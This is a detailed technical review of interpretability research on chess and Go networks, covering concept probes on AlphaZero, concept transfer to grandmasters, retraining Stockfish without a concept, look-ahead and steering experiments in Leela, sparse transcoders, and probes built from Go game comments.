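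Suppose Black has just captured White's queen and White can recapture. Counting the pieces on the board puts White nine points behind, but after the recapture the queens are even. Stockfish's evaluation function does not need to allow for this, because the engine's search continues until such an exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange and use the network's estimate, which will be better if the network accounts for the coming recapture. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the probe picked up this look-ahead, and so came closer to the real balance of the position than its labels did.

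This was the first combination of concept, block and training step that McGrath and colleagues examined, so they did not choose it for its neat result. The explanation is still a hypothesis. A static evaluation is also most misleading in the middle of a queen exchange, so any probe with some information about possible captures would make its largest errors there. McGrath and colleagues expect that many probe errors are simply failures of the probe. Errors are worth studying if the positions involved have something in common, as these did.

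The example also shows a weakness of r² as a measure of what a network represents. When a network encodes a better version of a human concept, a probe trained on the human version gets a lower r².

### What the scores leave open

The L1 penalty makes some concepts look more weakly encoded than they are. McGrath and colleagues imagine 64 activations, one per square, each equal to 1 if the opponent's queen stands on that square and can be captured, and 0 otherwise. Their sum would decode "can capture the queen" perfectly. But queens stand on some squares far more often than on others, so the penalty can push the weights for rare squares to zero, and the probe then misses captures there.

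A simplified calculation shows the effect. Let p be the share of positions in which the queen can be captured on a particular square, and let w be the probe's weight for that square. Without a constant term, the square contributes p(1 − w)² to the average error and λw to the penalty. The total is lowest at

w = 1 − λ/(2p),

or at zero if this is negative. With λ = 0.01, one of the values used for continuous concepts, a square with p = 5% gets a weight of 0.9. A square with p = 0.5% or less gets no weight at all, and the probe misses every queen there, even though the network has marked it. This may be why so many of the concepts that the probes failed to decode involve pawns. There are more pawns than other pieces, so information about them is spread over more of the board.

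Probe results are also harder to interpret when the concept is subjective. Stockfish's threat score depends on which threats exist and how much each is worth. If a probe predicts the score poorly, the network may not compute the threats, or it may compute them but value them differently. More specific concepts help separate these cases. The probes accurately decoded whether a player could capture the queen or faced mate in one, so the network does compute at least some threats. Even a perfect match with Stockfish 8 would show agreement with only one version of one engine, whose judgement differs from that of other engines and grandmasters.

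High scores are ambiguous too, because the probe may have found something that merely accompanies the concept. Testing on new positions does not rule this out if the two also occur together there. Changing only the concept would separate them, but the rules of chess often make that impossible. For example, if Black's queen is pinned, it shields the king from an attacking piece. Moving the queen out of danger would expose the king to check, so the researcher can't remove "the queen can be captured" without adding "the king is in check". The Elements dataset avoids this problem because colour and shape can be varied separately.

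There is also no r² threshold above which a concept counts as present. McGrath and colleagues give more weight to sharp increases across layers or training steps than to the absolute score. Such increases are harder to attribute to the probe alone, since its design stays the same throughout.

### Finding concepts without labels

Most scores stopped rising by about the tenth of the 20 blocks. McGrath and colleagues concluded that their concepts mainly covered the earlier blocks, and that the later blocks either select moves or compute things they had no label for. They made a first attempt to find these unlabelled computations with non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes the activations on each square as a sum of a few recurring patterns. One pattern in the third block counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to a square. Most patterns in later blocks remained unexplained.

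Several of the same researchers went further in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023). They looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people do not yet know, and then tried to teach them to grandmasters. In place of human labels, they used the preferences of AlphaZero's own search:

1. They generated 1,308 games of self-play and kept the positions where the final AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version from earlier in training preferred different moves. The two versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale, the standard rating system in chess. This left 3,974 positions in which the best move probably depended on something AlphaZero had learned late.
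2. From each position they ran the search, and compared the continuation it chose with a clearly worse one from the same search tree.
3. They recorded the network's activations at each step of both continuations and looked for a vector v that satisfies v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step, where z⁺ belongs to the chosen line and z⁻ to the worse one.
4. Of all the vectors that meet these conditions, they took the one whose entries have the smallest total absolute size, so that it uses few activations.

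A vector of zeros would meet the conditions, so a working version also needs a minimum gap between the two sides of each inequality. The inequality is reversed for plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece.

The vector plays the same role as a concept activation vector, but it describes a plan that unfolds over several moves, whereas McGrath and colleagues probed single positions. The method still assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction, so it would miss concepts with a nonlinear encoding, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge.

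They first tested the method on concepts with known labels. At the last block, the conditions held in 99% of held-out cases for the presence of a particular piece, 92% for strategic themes from a standard set of chess puzzles, and 76% for Stockfish's concepts. Adding the vectors for strategic themes to AlphaZero's activations, a form of steering, improved its moves in puzzles on the same theme, and more accurate vectors helped more. At least for these human themes, the vectors captured something that affects the network's moves.

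### Filtering for usefulness and novelty

The search for vectors produced many candidates, but some were known ideas and others were patterns that fitted only a single position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them with two tests.

The first test was whether a concept could be taught to another network. For each vector, the researchers collected prototypes, positions where AlphaZero's preferred line satisfies the vector's conditions. The student was the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's top move on fewer than 20% of these prototypes. They trained it to imitate AlphaZero on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained a second student to imitate AlphaZero on random positions from AlphaZero's games, because imitating a stronger player might help even if the positions weren't chosen for the concept.

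Students learned faster from the prototypes. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, reports that 50 passes through a small set of prototypes brought a student to a level that had taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play training. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

The second test compared AlphaZero's games with human games. Schut and colleagues passed 17,184 positions from each source through the network and measured the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions they span. At the last block, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. The raw inputs had almost equal ranks, 728 and 730, so the difference does not simply come from more varied piece placements.

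They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions in the human games, and separately from the same number of main directions in AlphaZero's games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's directions gave the closer match for every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. About 17 of every 1,000 original vectors passed both tests.

The novelty test is objective but indirect. It shows that a vector fits activations from AlphaZero's games better than those from human games, but a person could know an idea well and rarely get to play it. Schut and colleagues themselves describe many of the concepts as familiar ideas in unfamiliar combinations.

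The difference in rank also matters for ordinary probing. McGrath and colleagues used only human games for their probes, so they could not detect a concept that appears only in the kinds of positions AlphaZero reaches against itself. The dataset limits what a probe can find, as does the list of concepts.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Four of the world's best players took part: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each received three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each round. They spent two hours on a first set of puzzles, one hour studying AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and two hours on new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move and the player's comments contained no faulty reasoning.

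| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

The journal version gives the last result as 7 of 15, but the improvement of 6 percentage points listed beside it and the 44% in the 2023 paper both fit 7 of 16. Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 52 (46%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two.

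One concept combined improving the placement of the pieces with exploiting small weaknesses. In one puzzle for this concept, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square in the centre. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn near the king, and then retreated to the same square. Several moves later, White gave up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a sacrifice that leaves White better if the pawn has advanced but lost if it hasn't. The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

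Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and its results support no more than that. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But the total gain of 11 puzzles combines eight improvements, three ties and two declines. If each concept counts as one observation, that spread implies a standard error of at least about 0.3, which would put the average gain less than three standard errors above zero. This calculation also treats the concepts as independent, but concepts taught to the same player are not fully independent.

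A more serious weakness is that the grandmasters had no comparison group, whereas the student networks had a control that learned from random AlphaZero positions. The grandmasters may have learned to look for surprising, AlphaZero-like moves in general. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility and reply that such experienced players already look for moves that aren't obvious. A second group that studied random AlphaZero solutions would have tested this explanation. The puzzles were also split randomly, with only four per concept in each round, so the rounds may have differed in difficulty.

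### What a list of named concepts misses

Even if the grandmasters learned only a general style, the work with student networks shows that AlphaZero's activations contain useful structure that the labeled concepts had missed. A supervised probe can test only for concepts that researchers think to look for. Good scores on 209 human concepts therefore show that the network has much in common with human chess, but not how much of the network those concepts cover.

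Researchers who find a vector without a label still have to work out what it means. Schut's thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (Schut, 2025), divides extracting knowledge from a model into four stages: deciding what an explanation should achieve, locating the knowledge, checking that it affects the model's behaviour, and translating it into a form people understand. A researcher using a labelled probe starts from a human concept, so the translation comes first. For the unlabelled AlphaZero vectors, it came last, and the grandmasters had to learn from examples instead of a definition.

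Schut and colleagues also tried to describe the new vectors by linking them to known concepts that tend to occur in the same positions. They linked the concept with the bishop manoeuvre to "space" and "recapture". These links give a rough idea of its content, but the resulting graph contained 29% of all possible links, so a single link is not very specific. The written descriptions of the concepts are the researchers' own interpretations, which they warn may be incomplete.

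The method also depended on resources that chess provides. AlphaZero's search ranks alternative continuations, researchers can compare saved versions of the network to find what it learned late, and strong players can check a proposed plan by calculation. Using the method on a language model would require a substitute for each, starting with a reliable way to tell which of two continuations is better.

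## Stockfish and Leela: whether a decodable concept affects the move

The AlphaZero probes showed which human concepts are decodable from a strong chess network, but not which ones the network needs to play well. Two other chess programs let researchers test this more directly. Stockfish's network is small enough to retrain many times, so researchers can remove one concept from its training data and measure how much weaker the program becomes. Leela Chess Zero now uses a transformer with one token for each square, so researchers can change what the network has computed about a single square and check whether its top move changes.

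### Retraining Stockfish without a concept

An old version of Stockfish supplied many of the labels for the AlphaZero probes, but since version 12 the program has used a small neural network to evaluate positions. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) probed this network for Stockfish's hand-written concepts. Material was the easiest to decode, and king safety and threats were the hardest. Despite the low score for king safety, the network correctly favoured the defender in two example positions where the hand-written function favoured the attacker because the defender's king looked exposed. The low score therefore did not show that the network judged attacks badly, and the researchers needed another way to measure how much a concept matters.

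They got it by making versions of the program play each other. In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), Pálsson and Björnsson took these steps for each of six concepts:

1. Train the network of Stockfish 15.1 from scratch, skipping every position in which the concept is present. Other positions fill the gaps, so each training batch stays the same size.
2. Play 9,000 games between this version and one trained on all the data, 3,000 at each of three search depths.
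3. Convert the result into a loss of Elo points.
4. Train probes for the concept on both networks, and on an untrained one, and compare their accuracy with the Elo loss.

"Queen advantage" means only one side has a queen, and the three "pair" concepts mean only one side has the pair. "Opposite-coloured bishops" means each side has a single bishop and the two stand on squares of different colours. The researchers made up the last concept, exactly five pawns on dark squares, because they expected it to be irrelevant.

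| Concept removed | Score against the regular version | Elo loss |
|---|---|---|
| Queen advantage | 45.5% | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Bishop pair | 46.9% | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Rook pair | 48.3% | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Knight pair | 48.6% | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Opposite-coloured bishops | 49.0% | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Five dark-square pawns | 49.7% | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

The order mostly agrees with chess books, which value the bishop pair highly and the knight pair much less. The loss for the made-up concept is indistinguishable from zero, as expected. Even the largest loss is modest: a program that had never trained on a position where only one side had a queen still scored 45.5%. These losses probably understate the damage, because the search can look ahead to the point where a misjudged advantage wins or loses something.

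Removing positions could also have harmed the network in ways unrelated to the concept. To check this, Pálsson and Björnsson estimated the value in pawns that each version assigned to a piece. The version trained without queen advantages valued the queen at about half a pawn less than the regular one did. The version without bishop pairs undervalued the second bishop, and the one without knight pairs overvalued the second knight. One would expect these errors from the missing data. The check can't rule out all side effects, since positions with a bishop pair may share other features that the training data also lost. The Elo loss also depends on how often a concept comes up, so a concept that decides the game but appears once in a thousand games would hardly affect it.

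### Probe accuracy compared with Elo loss

Pálsson and Björnsson trained three kinds of probe on a million positions: a linear probe, a set of decision trees, and a small neural network with two hidden layers. They probed the second layer of Stockfish's network. The raw input is still fairly easy to read after the first layer, and the computation splits after the second layer into eight branches according to how many pieces are left on the board.

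They then calculated the correlation between Elo loss and three probe results: plain accuracy on the regular network, the drop in accuracy when the network had trained without the concept, and the gain in accuracy over an untrained network.

| Probe | Accuracy | Drop after removal | Gain over untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Decision trees | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
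| Neural network | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

Plain accuracy is therefore a moderate guide to importance, and the drop after removal is a much better one, but these correlations are based on only six concepts. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.73 from six points is about −0.2 to 0.97, and for a correlation of 0.92 it is about 0.4 to 0.99. The small difference between the linear and neural probes in the first column means little.

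A second calculation shows more clearly how little plain accuracy helps in predicting Elo loss. Pálsson and Björnsson predicted each concept's loss from a line fitted to the other five. Predictions from the linear probe's accuracy were off by 9.6 points on average, while guessing the average loss of the other five would be off by 10.2. With the neural probe's drop after removal, the error fell to 3.7.

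The better measure is harder to use because it requires retraining the network. In chess, anyone who has retrained the network can measure the concept's importance directly by playing games, and no longer needs the probe for that. The drop would be more useful in a field where retraining is possible but the result is hard to score.

### Why the bishop pair and the knight pair look alike

Probes decoded the bishop pair and the knight pair almost equally well, although losing the bishop pair lowered the program's rating by about twice as many Elo points. A likely reason is that the two concepts are nearly the same function of the board, since each is true when one side has two pieces of a certain type and the other does not. Any network that evaluates chess positions has to track how many bishops and knights each side has, and a probe can compute both concepts from those counts.

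A pair of bishops and a pair of knights have quite different values in play. Two bishops normally stand on different colours, so together they can attack every square, while a second knight doesn't complement the first like this. To evaluate positions well, a network must learn that two bishops are worth more than twice one bishop. A probe that reads the piece counts doesn't show whether the network has learned this. Retraining does, because a network trained without the relevant positions lacks the bonus but still has the counts. Removing those positions noticeably reduced accuracy for the queen advantage and the bishop pair, but hardly changed it for the less important concepts.

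The untrained-network control probably failed for a related reason. It measures how much easier training made a concept to decode, not whether the concept helps the network. Training may make both knight and bishop counts easier to decode, and subtracting the untrained network's score then leaves the two concepts as hard to tell apart as before. Pálsson and Björnsson conclude only that the control was unhelpful in their setting. Their result doesn't count against using it to check whether a network has learned a concept.

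### A compressed layer with a known answer

Linear probes can miss a concept that is present. This is hard to show in an ordinary network because nobody knows what a layer contains, so Pálsson and Björnsson built a network whose layer contents they knew.

It was an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow layer. The input was a chess position written as 768 zeros and ones, one for each combination of square, piece type and colour. The narrowest layer had 32 activations, and the trained network reproduced its input with 99.7% accuracy. The output is computed only from those 32 activations, so they must contain any concept that a probe can find in the output.

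The researchers probed both layers during training for two concepts, "White has a queen" and "White's queen is on its starting square". In the reconstruction, accuracy kept rising or reached 100%. In the narrow layer, the linear probe's accuracy rose, levelled off and then fell, as if the network were losing the information. The neural probe's accuracy followed the accuracy in the reconstruction.

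Compression can make a linear probe fail. Suppose a queen can stand on four squares, and a layer stores its position as a single number from 1 to 4. A linear probe for "the queen is on square 2" has only one cut-off, so it can't separate 2 from both 1 and 3. A neural probe can combine two cut-offs, "above 1.5" and "below 2.5".

Pálsson and Björnsson say the test is artificial, and few layers in a large model are as narrow as 32 activations. The result still affects how to interpret probe scores that fall from one layer to the next. In his doctoral thesis, *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson (2024) relates it to the AlphaZero concepts that became harder to decode in later layers. Training a neural probe alongside the linear one is an easy way to check whether a layer has discarded a concept or re-encoded it. If only the linear probe's score falls, the encoding has probably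 changed.

### Evidence that Leela looks ahead

Stockfish's retraining experiment measures how much a concept helps over thousands of games, but it doesn't show how a network uses the concept to choose a particular move. Researchers studied this in Leela, whose transformer is closer in design to a language model than Stockfish's network is.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated whether Leela's network works out future moves internally or only recognises promising patterns. They studied a version of Leela with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2. They switched off the program's search, so the network had to choose each move in a single pass. It still plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

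In one puzzle from Jenner and colleagues, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4, which they count as three moves. If the network computes the checkmate before it selects the knight move, what it has computed about h4 should affect that selection, even though nothing happens on h4 until the third move.

They tested this with activation patching, an intervention that copies activations from one run of the network into another:

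1. Make a small change to the position, such as removing one piece. Keep the change only if it strongly affects Leela's preferred move but hardly affects that of a weaker network. This favours details that matter for deeper calculation.
2. Run Leela on the changed position and save its activations.
3. Run Leela on the original position, but at one layer replace the activations for one square with the saved ones.
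4. Measure how far the log odds of the correct move fall. If p is the move's probability, its log odds are ln(p/(1 − p)).

The copied activations come from a real position, so they are less artificial than a vector of arbitrary size, but the network does not normally combine activations from two runs.

Across 22,500 puzzles, patching the third move's target square at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, the researchers looked at the 61 squares left after excluding that target, the first move's target and the square they had changed. Patching the most influential of these in each puzzle lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to about 37%.

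They also found a route the information takes. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, and one of this network's 360 heads, in layer 12, often carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's. Each head has 4,096 attention weights, one for every pair of squares. Setting only the weight for that pair to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 to zero together had a much smaller effect.

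Other heads link squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. When the third move was a rook move, the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information away from the move's target square, which made it harder for the network to compute what the rook could do from there. In puzzles with more than three moves, this kind of block lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

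Only after these interventions did Jenner and colleagues train a probe, and they modelled it on the layer-12 head. For each square y, it computes

(U h_y) · (V h₁),

where h_y is the list of activations for that square, h₁ is the list for the first move's target square, and U and V are learned matrices. The square with the highest score is the predicted target of the third move. The probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% on a network with random weights. An ordinary linear probe on one square's activations can't express a relation between two squares in this way. The idea of probing carried over from AlphaZero to a transformer, but the researchers had to change the form of the probe to fit how the network moves information around.

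The researchers kept only puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, because these are the most likely to need look-ahead. In 83% of these puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the first two moves had the same target square, usually because Black captured a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining 17%. The experiments show that Leela looks ahead in some difficult positions, but not how often it does so in ordinary play.

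*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes still predicted the seventh move's target square better than probes on a random network did, though with low accuracy. The effects depended heavily on which moves shared a target square, so an average over all puzzles hides large differences between types of puzzle.

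In Cruz's results, probes could decode the opponent's replies (the second and fourth moves) from the network's activations, but the network wasn't shown to use them. When these replies had target squares of their own, patching those squares had no significant direct effect in any type of puzzle. The network may not use this information, or it may use it through many small routes that patching one square at a time doesn't reveal. The null result is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use the replies, just as a failed probe is weak evidence that a network doesn't represent a concept.

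### When a correct look-ahead loses

A network can also compute the right move, use that computation in its decision and still output a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found thousands of such cases in the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. They used a technique called the logit lens, which finds the top-ranked move at each layer by switching off the contributions of all later layers and passing the result through the network's normal readout. In many puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, a middle layer ranked the correct move first but the final output didn't. After filtering much as Jenner and colleagues had, they were left with 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. Almost half of the forgotten puzzles ended in checkmate.

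The look-ahead experiments gave similar results on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's target square still had an unusually large effect, and so did the single weight in the layer-12 head. The probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. From these results alone, a researcher would expect the network to play the right move.

The moves themselves suggested a cause. In 87% of forgotten puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues measured this tendency with Stockfish 8's hand-written functions. For a concept c and a layer ℓ, they computed

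Δc_ℓ = Σ π_ℓ(m) · (c after move m − c before it),

where π_ℓ(m) is the probability that layer ℓ gives to move m. Suppose a layer gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 10 points and 30% to one that reduces it by 20. Its preference for king safety is then 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Early and middle layers leaned towards attack, and later layers increasingly preferred to protect their own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

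To test whether this shift causes the forgetting, the researchers steered the network. They calculated the direction in which a change in activations most increases the final preference for reducing threats, averaged it over ordinary positions, and pushed the activations the opposite way. At layer 13, this raised the share of puzzles solved in a general set of 10,000 from 88.6% to 92.4%. The best setting solved 519 puzzles that the unsteered network had missed and failed 129 that it had solved. On the separate collection of forgotten puzzles, it recovered 71.7%. Steering in random directions had a much smaller effect.

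This supports the explanation but doesn't settle it. With the same steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had got right, so steering does more than uncover moves the network had already found. Chess puzzles tend to reward attacking play, so a push towards attack should help with many of them whatever the reason for the original mistake. The location of the change is better evidence that the last layers override a good move. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move was still ranked first after the last attention step, and the final feed-forward step, which processes each square separately, then replaced it.

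The steering direction came from the network's own move probabilities, not from a probe, so the experiment doesn't show that a probe's weights would steer Leela equally well. The difference between these two sources of steering directions also matters for language models.

Had the forgotten puzzles come up in training, Leela's network would have learned to play the solutions. The network trains to imitate the results of a search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the puzzles, it devoted 93.1% of its visits to the correct move on average. The researchers think the network learned a preference for safety that works in ordinary games and applied it to positions where it doesn't. On puzzles that the network solves, the last layer helps the search find the move sooner, so removing that layer would not be a simple fix.

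### Breaking Leela into sparse features

All of these experiments began with a human idea, such as a future move or king safety. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, looked for the parts of the computation without choosing concepts first. They worked on BT4, a newer Leela network, and trained a sparse replacement for each of its layers. For the feed-forward part of a layer the replacement is a transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but instead of reproducing its input it predicts the layer's output:

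z = Top-K(W_E x + b_E), ŷ = W_D z + b_D.

Here x is the layer's input and ŷ is the predicted output. Top-K keeps the K largest numbers and sets the rest to zero, so only a few features are active on any square. A similar replacement for attention splits it into features, each of which carries a single number from some squares to others.

People then have to work out what each feature means. Lin and colleagues looked at the squares where a feature was most active, wrote a rule describing them, and checked the rule on other positions. Precision is the share of active squares that fit the rule, and recall is the share of rule-fitting squares where the feature is active.

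| Interpretation of the feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| Squares that one's own bishop can reach (layer 8) | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Squares where one's own queen or rook could give checkmate | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| A check that wins a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |

The simple features match their descriptions almost perfectly, but the tactical ones match much less well. Low recall may mean that the network divides an idea more finely than the human rule does. This can be hard to see with a labelled probe, which may add several narrow features together so that they look like one well-decoded concept. Three chess players rated the features for consistency on a scale from 1 to 5, giving averages of 4.15 for transcoder features, 3.73 for attention features and 2.05 for the network's original neurons.

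Lin and colleagues tested some features in a position where White can give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave to a pawn capture. The checkmate works because a white bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7, and because Black's rook doesn't defend that square. The researchers changed the features that seemed to represent each fact:

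| Intervention | Probability of the checkmate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Stop three attention features from carrying information from d3 to h7 | 23.4% |
| Subtract twice the contribution of those three features | 0.7% |
| Copy the feature for "the opponent's rook defends this square" to h7 | 9.3% |
| Remove the feature for "own pawn" on g2 | 90.6% |

The rook result is the clearest. When that feature was active on h7, the network behaved as if the pawn were defended, and several later features for attacking with the queen switched off. The drop to 0.7% is harder to interpret because subtracting a feature's contribution twice not only removes it but also pushes the activations in the opposite direction, possibly to values the network never produces.

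The last intervention removed the feature for White's pawn on g2, which few people would have thought to probe because the pawn has no part in the checkmate. Removing the feature made the network almost certain of the right move. Taking the pawn off the board had nearly the same effect, raising the move's probability to 91.7%. Lin and colleagues think that the pawn made White's position look well defended, which led the network to favor a slower move. This resembles the preference for safety in the forgotten puzzles, but the evidence here comes from one position in a different network.

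They also compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves in each position. Of all the features on either list, an average of only 7% appeared on both. Two candidate moves therefore depend on largely different features, and a concept that matters for one may have no effect on the other. A single score for how much the network uses a concept would average over these differences.

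Sparse features also appear in chess transformers other than Leela. *Chessformer* (2026) describes Maia-3, a network that imitates human players of different strengths, and reports that a transcoder trained on it yields features for a wide range of chess concepts. Maia-3 takes the player's rating as an input, so its level of play can be changed without changing its weights. Litman (2026) used this in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, switching off each attention head in turn and measuring the effect on moves that attack the king and queen at once. When the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth of the heads that mattered for these moves increased by 0.5 to 0.9 layers in the eight-layer network. Litman did not train probes, but his result suggests that the best layer to probe could depend on the input, even in a frozen network.

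### What chess provides for these tests

Pálsson and Björnsson could rank six concepts by importance because a chess program has an objective measure of success. Two versions can play thousands of games, and the result doesn't depend on a test set. Litman notes that single moves can also be checked, because a position has a limited number of legal moves and a strong engine can evaluate them. Sandmann and colleagues relied on this when they used search to show that the forgotten moves were correct. Some language tasks, such as arithmetic, have checkable answers, but there is no agreed measure of how much worse a model becomes when it loses a concept like "factual".

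According to Pálsson, training Stockfish's network from scratch takes only about 12 hours on a single gaming graphics card, a GeForce RTX 3080. A short program can recognise positions with a bishop pair and leave them out of training. Ravichander and colleagues did something comparable with verb tense in small text networks, but a large language model takes far more computing to train, and no short program can find every passage that involves factual claims.

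Researchers who can't retrain a model can instead try to erase a concept from its activations. Pálsson and Björnsson review earlier work on this approach and describe two problems. Later layers can recover some of what a linear method removes. The erasure can also destroy other information the network needs, because the probe that guides it may rely on features that merely correlate with the concept.

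## Go and Hex: concepts named in comments and concepts defined by board patterns

Chess researchers could label positions by running code, such as Stockfish's hand-written functions or a few lines that check for a bishop pair. Many human concepts can't be labelled this way. Go players constantly discuss *sente*, roughly the initiative, and good or bad shape, but no simple rule identifies them from the stones alone. Labels for such concepts have to come from what people write about a position, much as labels for a passage of text usually come from readers. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) used labels of this kind for Go in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*. They also labelled a few patterns by rule, so we can compare the two kinds of label on the same networks.

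### Labels from annotated Go games

The comments come from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers reviewed weaker players' games move by move until 2016. Tomlin and colleagues collected about 10,000 of these games and used the 9,524 played on the standard 19 × 19 board. These games have 458,182 comments, with a median length of 14 words.

For the keyword labels, the researchers recorded which of the 30 most frequent Go terms appeared in each position's comment. As a control, they did the same for 60 ordinary words. Half were the most frequent words in the comments, such as "the" and "white", and half were about as frequent as the Go terms, such as "hope" and "almost".

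The pattern labels came from rules written for four patterns. A wall is a connected line of at least four stones of one colour. An eye is an empty area completely surrounded by one colour. A cut is a move that stops the opponent from joining two groups, and a ladder is a chase across the board in which one player repeatedly threatens to capture and the other repeatedly escapes.

The researchers probed two networks. One learned to imitate human moves from 228,000 games and reached an Elo rating of about 1900 on an online server. The other, ELF OpenGo, was trained with reinforcement learning, much like AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero. For every word and pattern, they trained a linear probe with a sigmoid on each layer, including the raw board, and reported the AUROC at the best layer.

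The pattern probes had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the imitation network and 0.98 on ELF OpenGo. The keyword probes averaged only 0.68 and 0.70, with large differences between words:

| Word in the comment | Meaning | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Fuseki | Opening | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Ko | Repeated capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
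| Wall | Line of stones | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Atari | Threat to capture on the next move | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | Surrounded empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Cut | Move that separates two groups | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Sente | Initiative | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Up | Towards the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Walls, eyes and cuts were probed with both comment-based and rule-based labels. Ladders were by far the hardest of the four patterns, so the other three must average more than 0.96 with rule-based labels. With comment-based labels, those three score between 0.64 and 0.74.

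### Why comments are noisy labels

Reviewers often leave out what both players can see, such as an obvious eye. They also mention things that never happened in the game, as when they warn about a threat. Some terms, such as "up" and "force", also have everyday meanings and can appear in a comment about almost anything. These two were among the hardest words to predict.

A group of stones is in atari when it has only one liberty (an adjacent empty point). The imitation network's input already sorts stones by colour and number of liberties, so a linear probe should easily detect atari even from the raw board. However, the probe for the word "atari" reached only 0.69.

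An invented example shows how a perfect detector can get such a score. Suppose 500 of 1,000 positions contain a group in atari, and reviewers mention atari in 10% of those and 2% of the others:

| | Comment mentions atari | Comment does not |
|---|---|---|
| Atari on the board | 50 | 450 |
| No atari on the board | 10 | 490 |

Atari is present in 50 of the 60 positions with the word (83%) and in 450 of the 940 without it (48%). For a detector that outputs only yes or no, with ties counted as half, the AUROC is

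0.5 + (0.83 − 0.48)/2 ≈ 0.68.

The detector makes no mistakes about the board but scores no better than the average keyword probe, so a low keyword score is very weak evidence that a network lacks the concept.

High keyword scores also need careful interpretation. Pincers, fuseki and *joseki* (standard sequences of moves, with an AUROC of 0.87) occur mainly in the opening, so a probe could predict these words partly from how few stones are on the board. Go terms were significantly easier to predict than control words overall, but the control word "opponents" reached AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.89, and on ELF OpenGo only "pincer" scored higher. Tomlin and colleagues think such control words are predictable because they correlate with Go concepts. A Go term's probe may likewise detect some other feature of the positions in which reviewers use the term.

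### What the comparison between layers and networks shows

Probes decoded the rule-based patterns best from early layers and the keywords best from middle to late layers. Tomlin and colleagues conclude that comments describe more abstract patterns than simple rules can capture. The results also fit another explanation. Reviewers mention a cut when it matters, and whether a cut matters may be easier to decode from later layers than whether one exists, because those layers are closer to the choice of a move. This selection could therefore affect the comparison between layers, whereas random errors in the comments would lower the scores at every layer and leave the comparison informative.

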